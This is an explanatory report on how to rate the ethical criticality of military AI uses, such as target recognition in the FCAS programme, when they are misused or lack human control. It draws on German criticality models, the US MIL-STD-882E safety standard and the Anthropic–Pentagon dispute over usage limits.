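# Ethical criticality of defence AI use cases when misused or left without human control

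## The question and the military background

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for work as different as scheduling aircraft repairs and picking out targets. A use case is one such task together with its setting, users and purpose. Some use cases are more ethically critical than others, meaning they could lead to more serious wrong or harm, especially if someone misuses the system or the people who should control it cannot.

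In *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, aerospace engineers Azzano, Boria and colleagues listed eight uses of AI in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European plan for a fighter aircraft that would fly and share data with drones. They judged three to be relatively uncritical: cyber security, operator training, and the analysis of maintenance and other life-cycle data. They wrote that the other five have aspects that might become critical if people misuse them or if mechanisms for human control and intervention do not limit them sufficiently.

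### The engineers and their project

The nine authors worked for Airbus Defence and Space, which was engineering the system. They wrote in connection with the FCAS Forum, an expert panel that Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE started in 2019 to propose ethical and legal "guard rails" for the programme. Airbus called the panel independent in its press release *Future Combat Air System* (2020), and the members did include two German ministries, universities, foundations and think tanks. But the panel was not fully independent, since Florian Keisinger, one of the nine authors, opened its meeting of 2 October 2020 and presented the agenda, according to the FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020). The ethical sorting of the system is still worth considering, because the engineers knew the design better than most outsiders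 could, but their company stood to build it, so readers have reason to want their arguments as well as their conclusions.

The white paper is undated. It cites a document from July 2020, and the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021) record that the paper was presented as work in progress on 30 April 2021. The paper, or at least the version presented there, therefore dates from between July 2020 and April 2021.

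FCAS began in 2017 as a Franco-German programme to replace France's Rafale jets and the Eurofighters that Germany and Spain fly. Spain joined later. The retired German general Ansgar Rieks described the design in a 2024 interview in Ethics and Armed Forces, *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*. The central element was a piloted command fighter accompanied by drones called "remote carriers". A combat cloud, a shared data network with its software, would connect them to older aircraft and other forces. Planners were aiming for 2040.

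In June 2026 France and Germany agreed to abandon the joint FCAS fighter because Dassault Aviation and Airbus could not settle how to build it together. A German official said that the networking "core" of FCAS would continue (AFP, *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*, Space War). In July the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, insisted that FCAS had always been a system and never only an aircraft, and the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Merz und Macron* described the combat cloud as the remaining part, on which work would continue. Germany still has no replacement for the fighter. *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (Linnemann, 2026) reported in mid-November that the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, wants to choose by the end of March 2027 between joining the British-Italian-Japanese fighter programme GCAP and starting a new European project.

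The engineers' classification still applies without the aircraft they wrote it for, because none of the eight uses depends on that airframe. Several, such as merging sensor data into a shared picture, are part of any combat network, including the surviving part of FCAS.

### Eight uses, sorted in one sentence

| Use case | What the AI does | The engineers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mission planning and execution | Plans a mission in advance and replans it during the flight | Might become critical |
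| Target detection, recognition and identification | Finds possible targets and works out what they are | Might become critical |
| Situational awareness | Assembles one digital picture of the tactical situation, for people at displays or for other software | Might become critical |
| Flight guidance, navigation and control | Steers swarms of aircraft through complex manoeuvres, mainly by machine learning | Might become critical |
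| Threat assessment and aiming analysis | Analyses threats and aims weapons with neural networks, software that learns patterns from examples | Might become critical |
| Cyber security and resilience | Searches data for anomalies and hostile activity in computer networks | Relatively uncritical |
| Operator training | Helps to train the people who will operate the system | Relatively uncritical |
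| Reduced life-cycle cost | Analyses large data sets from production, maintenance and logistics | Relatively uncritical |

The engineers offered these eight uses as a representative selection, not a complete list. They sorted them in a single sentence, with almost no argument and with qualifications that the table leaves out. They wrote that the three milder uses only "seem" "relatively" uncritical "to the present day". They referred to the more critical uses only as "others", so the five in the table are those left after removing the three they named.

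The test is also lopsided, because the engineers considered improper use and weak human control only for the "others". They did not ask what would happen if someone misused a maintenance system, or if nobody could stop a cyber-defence tool that had gone wrong. If misuse can make target recognition critical, it might do the same for training software. A fair comparison would assume the same failure for both groups.

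The white paper comes closest to giving reasons in its closing list of open problems. Faster decisions might escalate a fight, because each side would see its window for action shrinking. An enemy could mislead even high-performing algorithms with fairly traditional deception. Political leaders might give AI-generated analyses too much authority. Engineers had yet to work out what human control would mean for weapon release, a lost data link or an unexpected target. These are serious worries, but Azzano and colleagues tied none of them to a particular use case. They looked closely only at target recognition, using part of a checklist from a European Commission expert group, and they conceded that the uses are too interrelated for a strict black-and-white division. Readers are left to work out why a use falls on one side or the other, and the natural starting point is what each use contributes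 to an attack.

### The steps of an attack

Air forces divide an attack into six steps, abbreviated F2T2EA: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In a case that the FCAS Forum sketched in April 2021, AI helps to search for the SA-22 Greyhound, a heavy four-axle air-defence truck with radar and 12 missiles. An attack on one would go through the six steps roughly as follows.

1. Find: a sensor on a drone, an aircraft or a satellite picks up something that might be the vehicle.
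2. Fix: the crew or the software establishes where the object is and what it is.
3. Track: sensors follow it, so that its position stays current if it drives off.
4. Target: someone decides whether to attack, selects a weapon, and checks that the law and the force's orders permit the strike.
5. Engage: the crew or the system releases the weapon.
6. Assess: sensors and analysts establish what the weapon hit and whether the force needs to attack again.

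Errors can occur well before anyone fires. According to the FCAS Forum minutes, an AI that has learned the wrong features may confuse the launcher with a heavy four-axle construction vehicle, and participants pointed out that the enemy could simply pull a coloured tarpaulin over the truck. Time is also short, because the SA-22 needs only four to six seconds from acquiring a target to firing. The sketch allowed 30 seconds for a human decision, but one objection was that this was very unrealistic in an aircraft, where the window is usually three to five seconds. The reply was that the system had to be designed to give the operator more time by gathering and processing data earlier. On that view, AI in the first steps is a source of error but would also help make a considered human decision possible in the fourth step.

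The six steps cover only the part of a mission that happens in real time. Slides for the same meeting, the FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), show planning, tasking and preparation before this part, and reporting and assessment after it. They also distinguish pre-planned targets from ad hoc ones. For a pre-planned target, much of the choosing is done before take-off.

Soldiers and engineers often describe the same process more abstractly as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Finding, fixing and tracking are roughly observing and orienting, targeting is deciding, and engaging is acting.

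### What the law and the orders require

Two duties in the law of armed conflict bear most directly on the targeting step. Distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Azzano and colleagues put this more loosely, as a requirement that damage to civilians be "proportional to the military aim". That wording could mislead, because the legal test uses the advantage expected from the attack itself, so an important war aim does not justify more civilian deaths in each strike.

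The truck shows how the two duties differ. If the software mistakes a construction vehicle for a launcher and the crew fires, the weapon hits a civilian object, which distinction protects. If the identification is right but the launcher stands beside an apartment block, the attack may still be disproportionate. Better recognition helps prevent the first error but does little to settle proportionality, which depends on who is nearby, what the weapon will do to them and how much destroying this launcher matters at this moment.

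Rules of engagement are orders from the chain of command that state when, how and to what degree a military unit may use force. A commander might forbid strikes within a certain distance of a hospital or require a senior officer's approval for any target in a town. Such rules can be stricter than the law but never more permissive. They also differ between missions, which is why the Airbus engineers wanted FCAS to have adjustable limits on where, when and under what conditions its functions operate.

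It is disputed how much of this a program could check for itself. Wolfgang Koch of Fraunhofer FKIE, who took part in the interview with Rieks, told Ethics and Armed Forces that he thinks algorithms can already determine what complies with the law and the rules of engagement. That is easy to believe of a rule that sets a fixed distance, but much harder to believe of the term "excessive", which requires someone to compare lives with military advantage when the two have no common unit.

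### A human in, on or out of the loop

The white paper distinguishes three positions a human can hold relative to the OODA loop. A human in the loop decides and acts. A human on the loop watches the system decide and act, and can intervene. When the human is out of the loop, the system decides and acts and no human can intervene. Azzano and colleagues called for human control, in or on the loop, at the "cardinal design points" of FCAS, but did not say which points those are.

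These labels fit single functions better than whole machines. A drone might correct its course in a gust faster than any person could react, yet still wait for a human order before it fires. The label also depends on which decision is being described. Koch gave the example of a frigate attacked by sea-skimming missiles. The crew sees them so late that the ship's systems evaluate the threats and assign weapons fully automatically. But the commander has deliberately switched those systems on, and would not do so during a sailing festival in Kiel. The human is in the loop for the decision to activate the system, but at best on the loop for each shot.

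### Where the eight uses act

The engineers placed only target recognition in the attack sequence, at the "find" and "fix" steps. For the other seven use cases, the reader has to infer the step from the task.

Situational awareness starts with the same two steps and continues through tracking into targeting, because the person who decides looks at the picture it produces. The engineers also expected other automated functions, including mission planning, to use that picture directly. If the software wrongly put a launcher on the map, that error could then change a flight plan before any human had seen it. Mission planning takes place before the first step and again whenever the plan changes in flight.

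Threat assessment and aiming fall under the target and engage steps, closer to weapon release than any other use on the list. Flight control for swarms supports several steps rather than belonging to one. It moves sensors to where they can find and track targets, and it can bring weapons within range.

The remaining three uses are outside the sequence. Training prepares the operator beforehand, life-cycle analysis affects which aircraft are fit to fly, and cyber security protects the networks that every step relies on.

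The engineers seem to have sorted the uses by their distance from the attack. The relatively uncritical uses are outside it, and the rest work inside it or prepare it directly. The white paper does not state this rule, but it fits all eight cases. Koch suggested a different standard in Ethics and Armed Forces in 2024. He said that the forum's working group had gone through the loop looking for ethically critical points, and that observing and orienting were "perhaps less critical", although one still had to find out whether the AI's picture was true. By that standard, target recognition and situational awareness would move towards the less critical group, where the engineers did not put them. The disagreement is about how much harm a false picture can do when a human still makes the decision.

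Cyber security, too, may be more ethically critical than its distance from the weapon suggests. The networks it protects include the data links an operator would use to call off an armed drone. If an attacker cuts those links, a human on the loop can no longer intervene.

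## What ethical criticality means

Defining an ethically critical use case as one that could lead to serious wrong or harm leaves open how to judge the harm and how much difference human control makes. The FCAS engineers did not settle either point. The details of the definition therefore come mainly from German advisers on AI policy, who wanted to know how strictly the state should regulate a piece of software, and American safety engineers, who wanted to know how thoroughly to check the software in a weapon.

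### Criticality in German AI policy

The Data Ethics Commission was an expert panel that advised the German government. It presented its opinion, with 75 recommendations, on 23 October 2019, according to *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK* (2020), the response by the digital industry association Bitkom.

The commission defined the criticality of an algorithmic system as its potential for harm, judged by the likelihood and severity of that harm. Severity depends on which rights are at stake, how many people suffer and how badly. It also includes harm to society as a whole, which can exceed the sum of the individual harms. Likelihood depends partly on the software's role in a decision, how complex the decision is and whether anyone can reverse its effects. The commission sorted applications into five levels and proposed stricter measures at each higher level.

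| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero or negligible | Nothing beyond the quality rules for ordinary products |
| 2 | Some | For example a published risk assessment, transparency duties and later checks |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, closer oversight, possibly through a live link to the system |
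| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

It is unclear which applications belong on level 1, the bottom of the pyramid. The Datenethikkommission's German text puts applications with "geringem" (low) potential for harm there, while the English version says "negligible". A use that could do a little harm might therefore need a risk assessment under the English version but no special measures under the German one. The commission also wanted to treat public authorities' use of algorithms as particularly sensitive in general, with a comprehensive risk assessment as the minimum. Read literally, this would move even an air force's maintenance software above level 1.

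The commission also distinguished three degrees of software involvement in decisions. In an algorithm-based decision, a person decides with the help of computed information. In an algorithm-driven decision, a person still decides, but the output leaves them little real freedom to choose. In an algorithm-determined decision, consequences follow automatically and nobody decides the individual case. The algorithm-driven kind matters most for defence, because it describes an officer who is formally in the loop but in practice can only agree. The commission wanted extra protection for people affected by such decisions, since the software's influence may be almost as great as when it decides alone.

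Heesen, Müller-Quade, Wrobel and several co-authors developed the idea further in *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* (2021), a paper for the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts. They defined criticality as a measure of the potential dangers of using an AI system in a specific context. The same system can be harmless in one context and highly critical in another, so they wanted to rate each use individually and objected to relying on a fixed list of dangerous fields.

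In their two-dimensional model, criticality rises with the possible harm to human life and other important legal interests, and falls as people's scope for action grows. The harm dimension includes likelihood, which depends on how widely people use the system, how long a dangerous situation lasts and whether the user can end or contain it. Containment gets harder as systems become more connected, because one system's mistake can become the next one's input. In a combat cloud, for example, a launcher wrongly placed on the shared map can distort flight plans.

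Heesen and colleagues also concluded that anyone who combines two AI systems has to treat the combination as a new system and rate it again. Eight separate ratings for the FCAS list would therefore not add up to a rating of FCAS as a whole.

The second dimension includes whether people can opt out, know enough to make a real choice, can undo the result and have a legal remedy. A customer can send back the wrong goods if an AI system orders them online, but later software improvements do nothing for someone killed by a fault in a car's AI system.

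Scope for action needs some adjustment as a dimension before it can be applied to weapons. A civilian who lives next to a launcher cannot opt out of an air strike or appeal against it beforehand. People on the ground have almost no scope for action in any use that leads to an attack, so their scope cannot be used to distinguish between such uses. The operator's scope does vary, depending on how much the operator knows, how much time there is to think, and whether a refusal has any effect.

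Heesen and colleagues did not design their model for this purpose, and they expressly excluded military applications and misuse for illegal ends. Excluding misuse is the more serious gap here because the FCAS wording is largely about misuse. The model is still a good guide to what makes harm severe and why context matters, but misuse has to be added to it.

### Severity and control in American system safety

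The American version is in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, a standard method for finding hazards in military equipment and reducing the risk from them. The current edition incorporates changes dated 27 September 2023, according to the listing for the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), but the definitions and numbers below are from 2012. At least the five control categories are still in use, since a supplement from AEDC, a US Air Force test organisation, relabels them from 1–5 to A–E for local purposes.

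Safety engineers usually rate a risk by combining the severity of a mishap with its probability. The Department of Defense uses four grades of severity: Catastrophic, Critical, Marginal and Negligible. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill or permanently and totally disable someone, cause significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. In a Negligible mishap, nobody loses a day's work and the loss is under $100,000.

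The department called the probability of failure of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. A manufacturer can estimate how often a valve fails from the record of similar valves, but most military software is written for one application and has no comparable record. The department therefore replaced probability with the degree of control the software has over the hardware. Severity and control together give a criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5.

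| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned way to detect a fault and intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
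| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies safety-critical information; several independent safeguards exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information for decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies information that matters for safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

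Under *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), engineers start with an identified hazard, work out how much control the software has over it, and combine that with the hazard's severity to find the index. The index sets the minimum checks required. At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code and run in-depth safety tests. At index 4 they need only run safety tests, and at index 5 they need do nothing further for safety. If a programme skips the checks for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High, and a manager must either pay for the checks or seek formal acceptance of that risk.

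The mistaken launcher makes a convenient illustration. Suppose the hazard is that a missile hits a construction vehicle and kills its driver. One death is enough to make this Catastrophic, and it stays Catastrophic whatever the software does. Only the software's role changes:

- Software that schedules the washing of aircraft has no influence on the strike. It belongs in category 5 and gets index 5.
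- Software that gives the crew general background, such as a map of where launchers have appeared before, might belong in category 4. It gets index 3.
- Software that identifies this vehicle as a launcher and prepares the shot, but leaves the crew to complete the command, belongs in category 3 if several independent safeguards can catch a mistake. It gets index 2.
- Software that fires unless an independent safety mechanism stops it in time belongs in category 2. It gets index 1.
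- Software that fires with no possibility of intervention belongs in category 1. It also gets index 1.

The driver dies in every case where the strike goes ahead. Criticality rises because there are fewer checks to stop a software error from causing a missile strike.

For a Catastrophic hazard, removing the last chance to intervene does not change the matrix's index, which is already 1, even though many people would regard this as the most important ethical step in the list. This is because the index guides how much analysis engineers should do, and category 2 already requires all of it.

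Software that only informs an operator can also be more critical than the list suggests. Category 4 is for "safety-related" information, a term the department reserves for hazards of Marginal or Negligible severity. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) concludes that category 3 is the best available score for software that supplies safety-critical information about a Catastrophic hazard, and that even this score requires independent safeguards. If the crew has no other way to check what the truck is, the recognition software does not qualify for category 3 and presumably moves up to index 1, although it never fires anything. This counts against Wolfgang Koch's suggestion that observing and orienting may be less critical than the later steps.

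The two Navy researchers and a colleague tried the method on a fictitious programme in which robots deliver hazardous packages to a specific person. A neural network has to pick out the recipient in a street where other people look similar, and a delivery to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap. Nagy and Sivapragasam thought that engineers would probably be unable to complete the index 1 checks on such a network, because nobody can review a trained network line by line like ordinary code. They advised giving the network less control, so that something else has to confirm the recipient before the robot hands over the package, which makes criticality in this sense partly a design choice.

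The standard did not directly address any of this. According to slides from a 2023 conference of the NDIA, an American defence industry association, the standard contained no guidance on AI and was under revision. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a successor would follow if the responsible council approved one.

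### Four things criticality is not

Criticality is not the probability that something will go wrong. A simple formula shows the difference:

expected harm = (chance of misuse or failure) × (harm expected if it happens)

This report takes criticality to concern the second factor, whereas the German models also count likelihood as part of it. The FCAS engineers wrote about what might happen if people misuse a system or fail to control it, which takes the misuse or failure as given. The chance that a failure then leads to harm is still relevant. For example, a mislabelled truck matters much more to a crew looking for something to attack than to a clerk counting traffic.

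Safety-criticality is narrower than ethical criticality. The Department of Defense calls a function safety-critical if its failure could directly cause a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, and a mishap is by definition unintentional. If a commander deliberately uses recognition software to find and kill civilians, and the software works perfectly, no mishap has occurred. The definition also covers only injury, illness, damage and environmental harm. Software that unfairly screens out recruits from one ethnic group wrongs them but causes none of these harms, so it would not count as safety-critical. The gap may have narrowed for wrongful strikes, since DeLuca and Vega reported that the 2023 changes fulfilled part of a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm. However, an accident standard is not an obvious place to deal with deliberate misuse.

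Criticality is also different from illegality. In their white paper, Heesen and colleagues give the example of a robot lawnmower whose noise breaks the rules at night, which is unlawful but hardly critical. They add in a footnote that military applications, by contrast, are intended and proper but can be extremely critical. For example, a lawful strike on a launcher beside a row of houses may satisfy both distinction and proportionality, but a software error during the strike could kill the residents.

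Finally, a critical use is not necessarily wrong. Koch's frigate commander relies on software that could kill people by mistake, and may be right to do so, because the crew might otherwise die. A criticality rating indicates how much could go wrong and therefore how much care the use demands. It leaves out the benefits and usually the alternatives, so a high rating alone doesn't show that the use is wrong. Level 5, the top of the German pyramid, is an exception, because calling an application "untenable" also means judging that society should not accept it.

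### Inherent and residual risk

Inherent risk is the risk of a use before any controls are counted. Residual risk is what remains if the controls are in place and work as intended. Two people who otherwise agree can rank uses in opposite orders if one is judging inherent risk and the other residual risk.

In an invented example, use A would do 100 arbitrary units of harm without controls and 5 with them, while use B would do 20 without controls and 15 with them. A ranks first on inherent risk, by a factor of five, and B ranks first on residual risk, by a factor of three. Both rankings are correct. They differ because A's controls prevent 95% of its harm, while B's prevent only a quarter.

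The FCAS wording concerns inherent risk. A use that "might become critical" if human control does not limit it sufficiently matches use A, which is acceptable while the controls hold but very bad if they fail. The objection that target recognition is safe because an officer approves every strike is about residual risk.

Residual risk also depends on an assumption that may be false, namely that the controls work. Let *q* be the chance that they fail completely, and assume that it is the same for both uses. The expected harm is then:

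- for use A: 5(1 − *q*) + 100*q* = 5 + 95*q*
- for use B: 15(1 − *q*) + 20*q* = 15 + 5*q*

The two are equal when *q* is 1/9. If A's controls fail more than about 11% of the time, A is the worse use even after counting them. B therefore ranks as the riskier use only for someone who is fairly confident in A's safeguards. An officer who has three seconds to approve a strike is a safeguard, but claiming that such an officer catches eight mistakes out of nine would require evidence.

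The US Department of Defense uses a similar pair of risk levels. The initial risk is the first assessment of a hazard, which stays fixed as a baseline, and the target risk is the level the programme manager plans to reach. The match is not exact, because the first assessment may already include safeguards that are part of the design. The department also ranks safeguards from most to least effective: removing the hazard through design, reducing it through design changes, engineered safety features, warning devices, and procedures and training. It advises against relying on procedures and training alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards. A residual rating that depends on a well-trained operator therefore deserves less trust than one that depends on a weapon being physically unable to fire outside a set area.

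When removing the controls from a use case, it is not always clear what counts as a control. In "software recommends targets to an officer", the officer could be a control on the use or part of the use itself. The American index treats the human check as part of the design, which is why software in category 3 gets a milder index than software in category 2. The index therefore does not measure inherent risk alone. To answer the FCAS question with it, one has to assume that the human check has failed and read the index again. The recognition software in the truck example then moves from index 2 to index 1. Official scales such as the British rating table present the same difficulty, because a reader has to find out which safeguards the raters had already counted.

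### Objections to the definition

One complaint about a single scale is that it groups together harms that have little in common. Under the American severity grades, for example, one death, a hundred deaths and a $10 million repair bill are all Catastrophic. Severity alone would not distinguish a strike on the truck driver from a strike on an apartment block.

Heesen and colleagues conceded that rating criticality greatly simplifies a complex matter, but argued that it can still give a workable, though not final, result if raters look at each case in its context and consider every dimension. They proposed to settle the relative weight of physical and non-physical harms through a process that includes everyone with a stake. That is reasonable, but it leaves the weighting undecided. They also set aside the question of whether it can be acceptable to disadvantage some people for the benefit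 of society as a whole, although commanders must face it when they judge proportionality.

Peter Dabrock, a professor at Erlangen-Nuremberg interviewed in the white paper, took a harsher view. He thought criticality was suitable at best for a first technical check in a particular field, and would give a false sense of certainty as a basis for trusting a system throughout its use. He seems right about numerical ratings. We can safely rank one use above another if it could do more harm of every kind, as a weapon that fires by itself could compared with a tool that schedules repairs. When two uses could cause different kinds of harm, the reasons for their ratings are more informative than the ratings themselves.

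People may also fail to foresee the harms, which is a serious problem for a definition that depends on what a system could do, especially when the system learns and is used in war. Heesen and colleagues accepted that nobody can yet reliably quantify, or even describe, the social harms of AI in advance. They therefore treated criticality as a precautionary tool for cases where people have reason to suspect a danger but cannot calculate it, and they wanted monitoring and complaint procedures to catch harms missed in the first rating.

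The first half of that reply has some technical support. Werner Damm, who directs a research centre in Oldenburg, explained in the same white paper that engineers can trace how a failure in one part would affect the whole system, whether or not that part uses AI. But they have no reliable way to find the probability that a learning system will misclassify something. This gap matters less if criticality is judged by assuming the failure and examining its consequences. For systems that do not exist yet, Armin Grunwald, who heads a technology assessment institute in Karlsruhe, recommended using plausible scenarios to prepare for later, more concrete assessments. The FCAS Forum's example of a truck covered with a tarpaulin is one such scenario.

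The second half of the reply is weaker in war. Complaint procedures work when the people affected are alive, know that software was involved and have someone to complain to. After an air strike, all three conditions may be unmet. A military rating therefore has to identify more problems at the start than a civilian one, and armed forces have to look for their own mistakes afterwards.

The remaining objection is that a measure of harm will miss wrongs that are not harms. The American standard clearly does, since its severity grades don't cover rights or fairness. The German sources avoid much of the problem by defining harm broadly. The Data Ethics Commission counted non-material harm, and Heesen and colleagues included discrimination, invasion of privacy, unfair treatment and danger to the stability of democracy. This makes the measure more complete but strengthens the first objection, because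 raters now have to compare, for example, a breach of privacy with a broken leg.

Even a broad notion of harm may not cover every wrong. Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates that person's dignity, even if a human would have killed them in the same way. The victim suffers no additional injury, so both killings would get the same grade on a severity scale. The definition of ethical criticality covers "wrong or harm" so that such an argument can count, but it needs separate justification.

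## What counts as improper use

The FCAS engineers did not explain what they counted as improper use. The term could cover a commander spying on a political rival or a tired crew trusting a screen too much. These cases need different precautions, and people disagree about who has the right to set the limits.

### Misusing a system that works

The clearest case of improper use is use for a wrongful purpose. For example, an officer might take software meant to trace enemy commanders through their phones and use it to trace a journalist who has embarrassed the army. This is misuse even if the software works exactly as its designers intended, and better performance makes the misuse worse because the journalist is easier to find.

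People can use a system improperly without bad intent if they use it outside its operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed and tested it. Suppose engineers test launcher-recognition software on summer images from central Europe, and a squadron then uses it in the Arctic in January. Snow hides the wheels and changes the outline of every vehicle. Nobody knows how often the software is right in these conditions, and the earlier test results are a poor guide.

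Repurposing means giving a system a more critical task than the one its assessors had in mind. The map of earlier launcher positions got index 3 on the American scale because it only gave the crew background information. If staff start sending aircraft to strike wherever the map suggests a launcher, with no independent check, the same software belongs at index 1. This shift may happen so gradually that nobody thinks to request a new assessment. A low criticality rating is therefore of little use unless someone keeps checking that the system is still used the way the assessors assumed.

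People can also loosen a system's settings to get more output. Recognition software often scores each object and reports those whose score passes a threshold. In an invented example, 1,000 vehicles use a road in one day and 20 of them are launchers.

| Setting | Vehicles reported | Launchers among them | Other vehicles among them | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16 | 14 | 2 | 88% |
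| Loose | 79 | 19 | 60 | 24% |

The loose setting finds five more launchers and wrongly flags 58 more vehicles. Using it is sensible if the software only directs a camera to where it should look next, but improper if a force lowers the threshold because it wants more targets and then treats each detection as it did before, as journalists have reported of the Israeli army in Gaza.

Finally, people can rely on a system more than its performance justifies. If four in five of a tool's reports are right, an analyst can reasonably use them to decide which images to examine first, but an analyst who passes them straight to a strike crew will send the crew to the wrong object one time in five. One cause of such overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A superior can also cause it by demanding more approvals an hour than anyone could check.

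### Malfunction and deception

Improper use is misuse of a system by the side that operates it. A malfunction is a fault in the system itself, as when the software mislabels a construction vehicle even though the squadron is using it for its intended task, in tested conditions and with every required check. Deception is carried out by the enemy, as with the coloured tarpaulin in the FCAS Forum's discussion. All three can end with a missile hitting the wrong truck, but they have different remedies. Engineers can repair faults and testers can try out disguises, but neither will prevent improper use, such as an officer using the system to trace a journalist.

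The boundaries between improper use, malfunction and deception are less clear in practice. If testers predicted that a learning system would err once in 20 cases, such an error is not a malfunction. If the crew fires on every result, the fault is in its reliance on the system. Deception can also become improper use. The first crew fooled by a tarpaulin is a victim of the enemy, but a force that has known about the trick for a month and changed nothing is trusting its software too much.

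### Improper use with humans in charge

The engineers were right to name improper use and insufficient human control as alternatives, because either can occur without the other. Wolfgang Koch's example of a frigate with automatic missile defence illustrates two of the four possible combinations of proper or improper use with sufficient or insufficient control.

| | People can direct and stop the system | People can do little once it is running |
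|---|---|---|
| **Proper use** | An analyst searches for launchers with tested software and confirms each one with a second sensor | A commander at sea switches on the automatic defence because missiles may arrive too fast for the crew |
| **Improper use** | Officials use AI to watch a whole population, and choose every search themselves | The commander leaves the automatic defence on during a sailing festival in Kiel |

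Misuse and a lack of human control can each occur without the other, but they interact. Human control can prevent misuse, for example when an officer with real authority refuses to trace a journalist. Over-reliance is a misuse that also weakens human control, since a person who approves everything controls little. Overlooking these links would be a less serious mistake than assuming that putting a human in the loop makes a use proper.

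Surveillance of a population is the best example of improper use under human control. Software links phone locations, number plates, purchases and travel records to named people, then summarises or scores each person for an analyst. Officials can read every summary and stop the system whenever they like, but if they are using it to track peaceful critics, their control only makes the surveillance more effective. Governments defend some bulk data collection as necessary against terrorism. Whether a particular programme is wrong depends on its purpose, legal basis and safeguards, so the number of human decisions in it cannot settle the question.

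AI matters here mainly because it removes a practical limit on how many files an agency can read. At one hour per file, reading about 340 million Americans' files once would take roughly 190,000 analysts a full year. No agency could spare that many, so most people's records went unread even where an agency could lawfully obtain them. Software that reads and summarises the files removes that accidental protection without any change in the law.

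A surveillance programme that caused no injury or physical damage would be rated Negligible on the American severity scale, but much higher under the German Data Ethics Commission's criteria. None of the eight FCAS uses is population surveillance, but software that merges drone images into a picture of a battlefield could also be used to monitor a city at home. That would be repurposing, and quite possibly use for a wrongful purpose too.

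### Who decides

Engineers know the conditions they tested a system in, commanders issue the rules of engagement, and legislators and courts decide what the law allows. These roles usually work together well enough, but less well when a supplier wants to exclude a use that its customer considers lawful, as happened between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

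Anthropic makes Claude, a general-purpose language model that can answer questions and, with access to other software, carry out tasks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers. As of January 2026, they allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

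In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. The company said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it supported every other lawful use of AI for national security.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each exception in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who handled the talks. The company thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it thought AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The weapons objection is essentially that autonomous warfare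 lies outside Claude's operational design domain, so it could stop applying as models improve. The surveillance objection is mostly about purpose, and more capable models would strengthen it.

The Pentagon objected to a private company having any such say. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael argued that Anthropic's terms would restrict the armed forces more than the law does, and that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also said Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. If they did propose this, it was a bad idea, because a crew with 30 seconds to decide, or only three, has no time to call its software supplier.

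However, the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Neither side disputed that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, or see what military users typed into it.

### The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy

The demand for all lawful uses became general policy while the talks were still going on. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), which he wanted to turn into an "AI-first" force. He set several requirements for suppliers:

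- Every contract for AI services must include "any lawful use" language. Officials had 180 days, until early July, to introduce it.
- Models must be free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.
- Models must not have ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Officials had 90 days to devise tests of objectivity for use in choosing suppliers.
- Suppliers must make it possible to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release.
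- AI systems must have open, modular interfaces, so that other firms can replace components without the main contractor's help.

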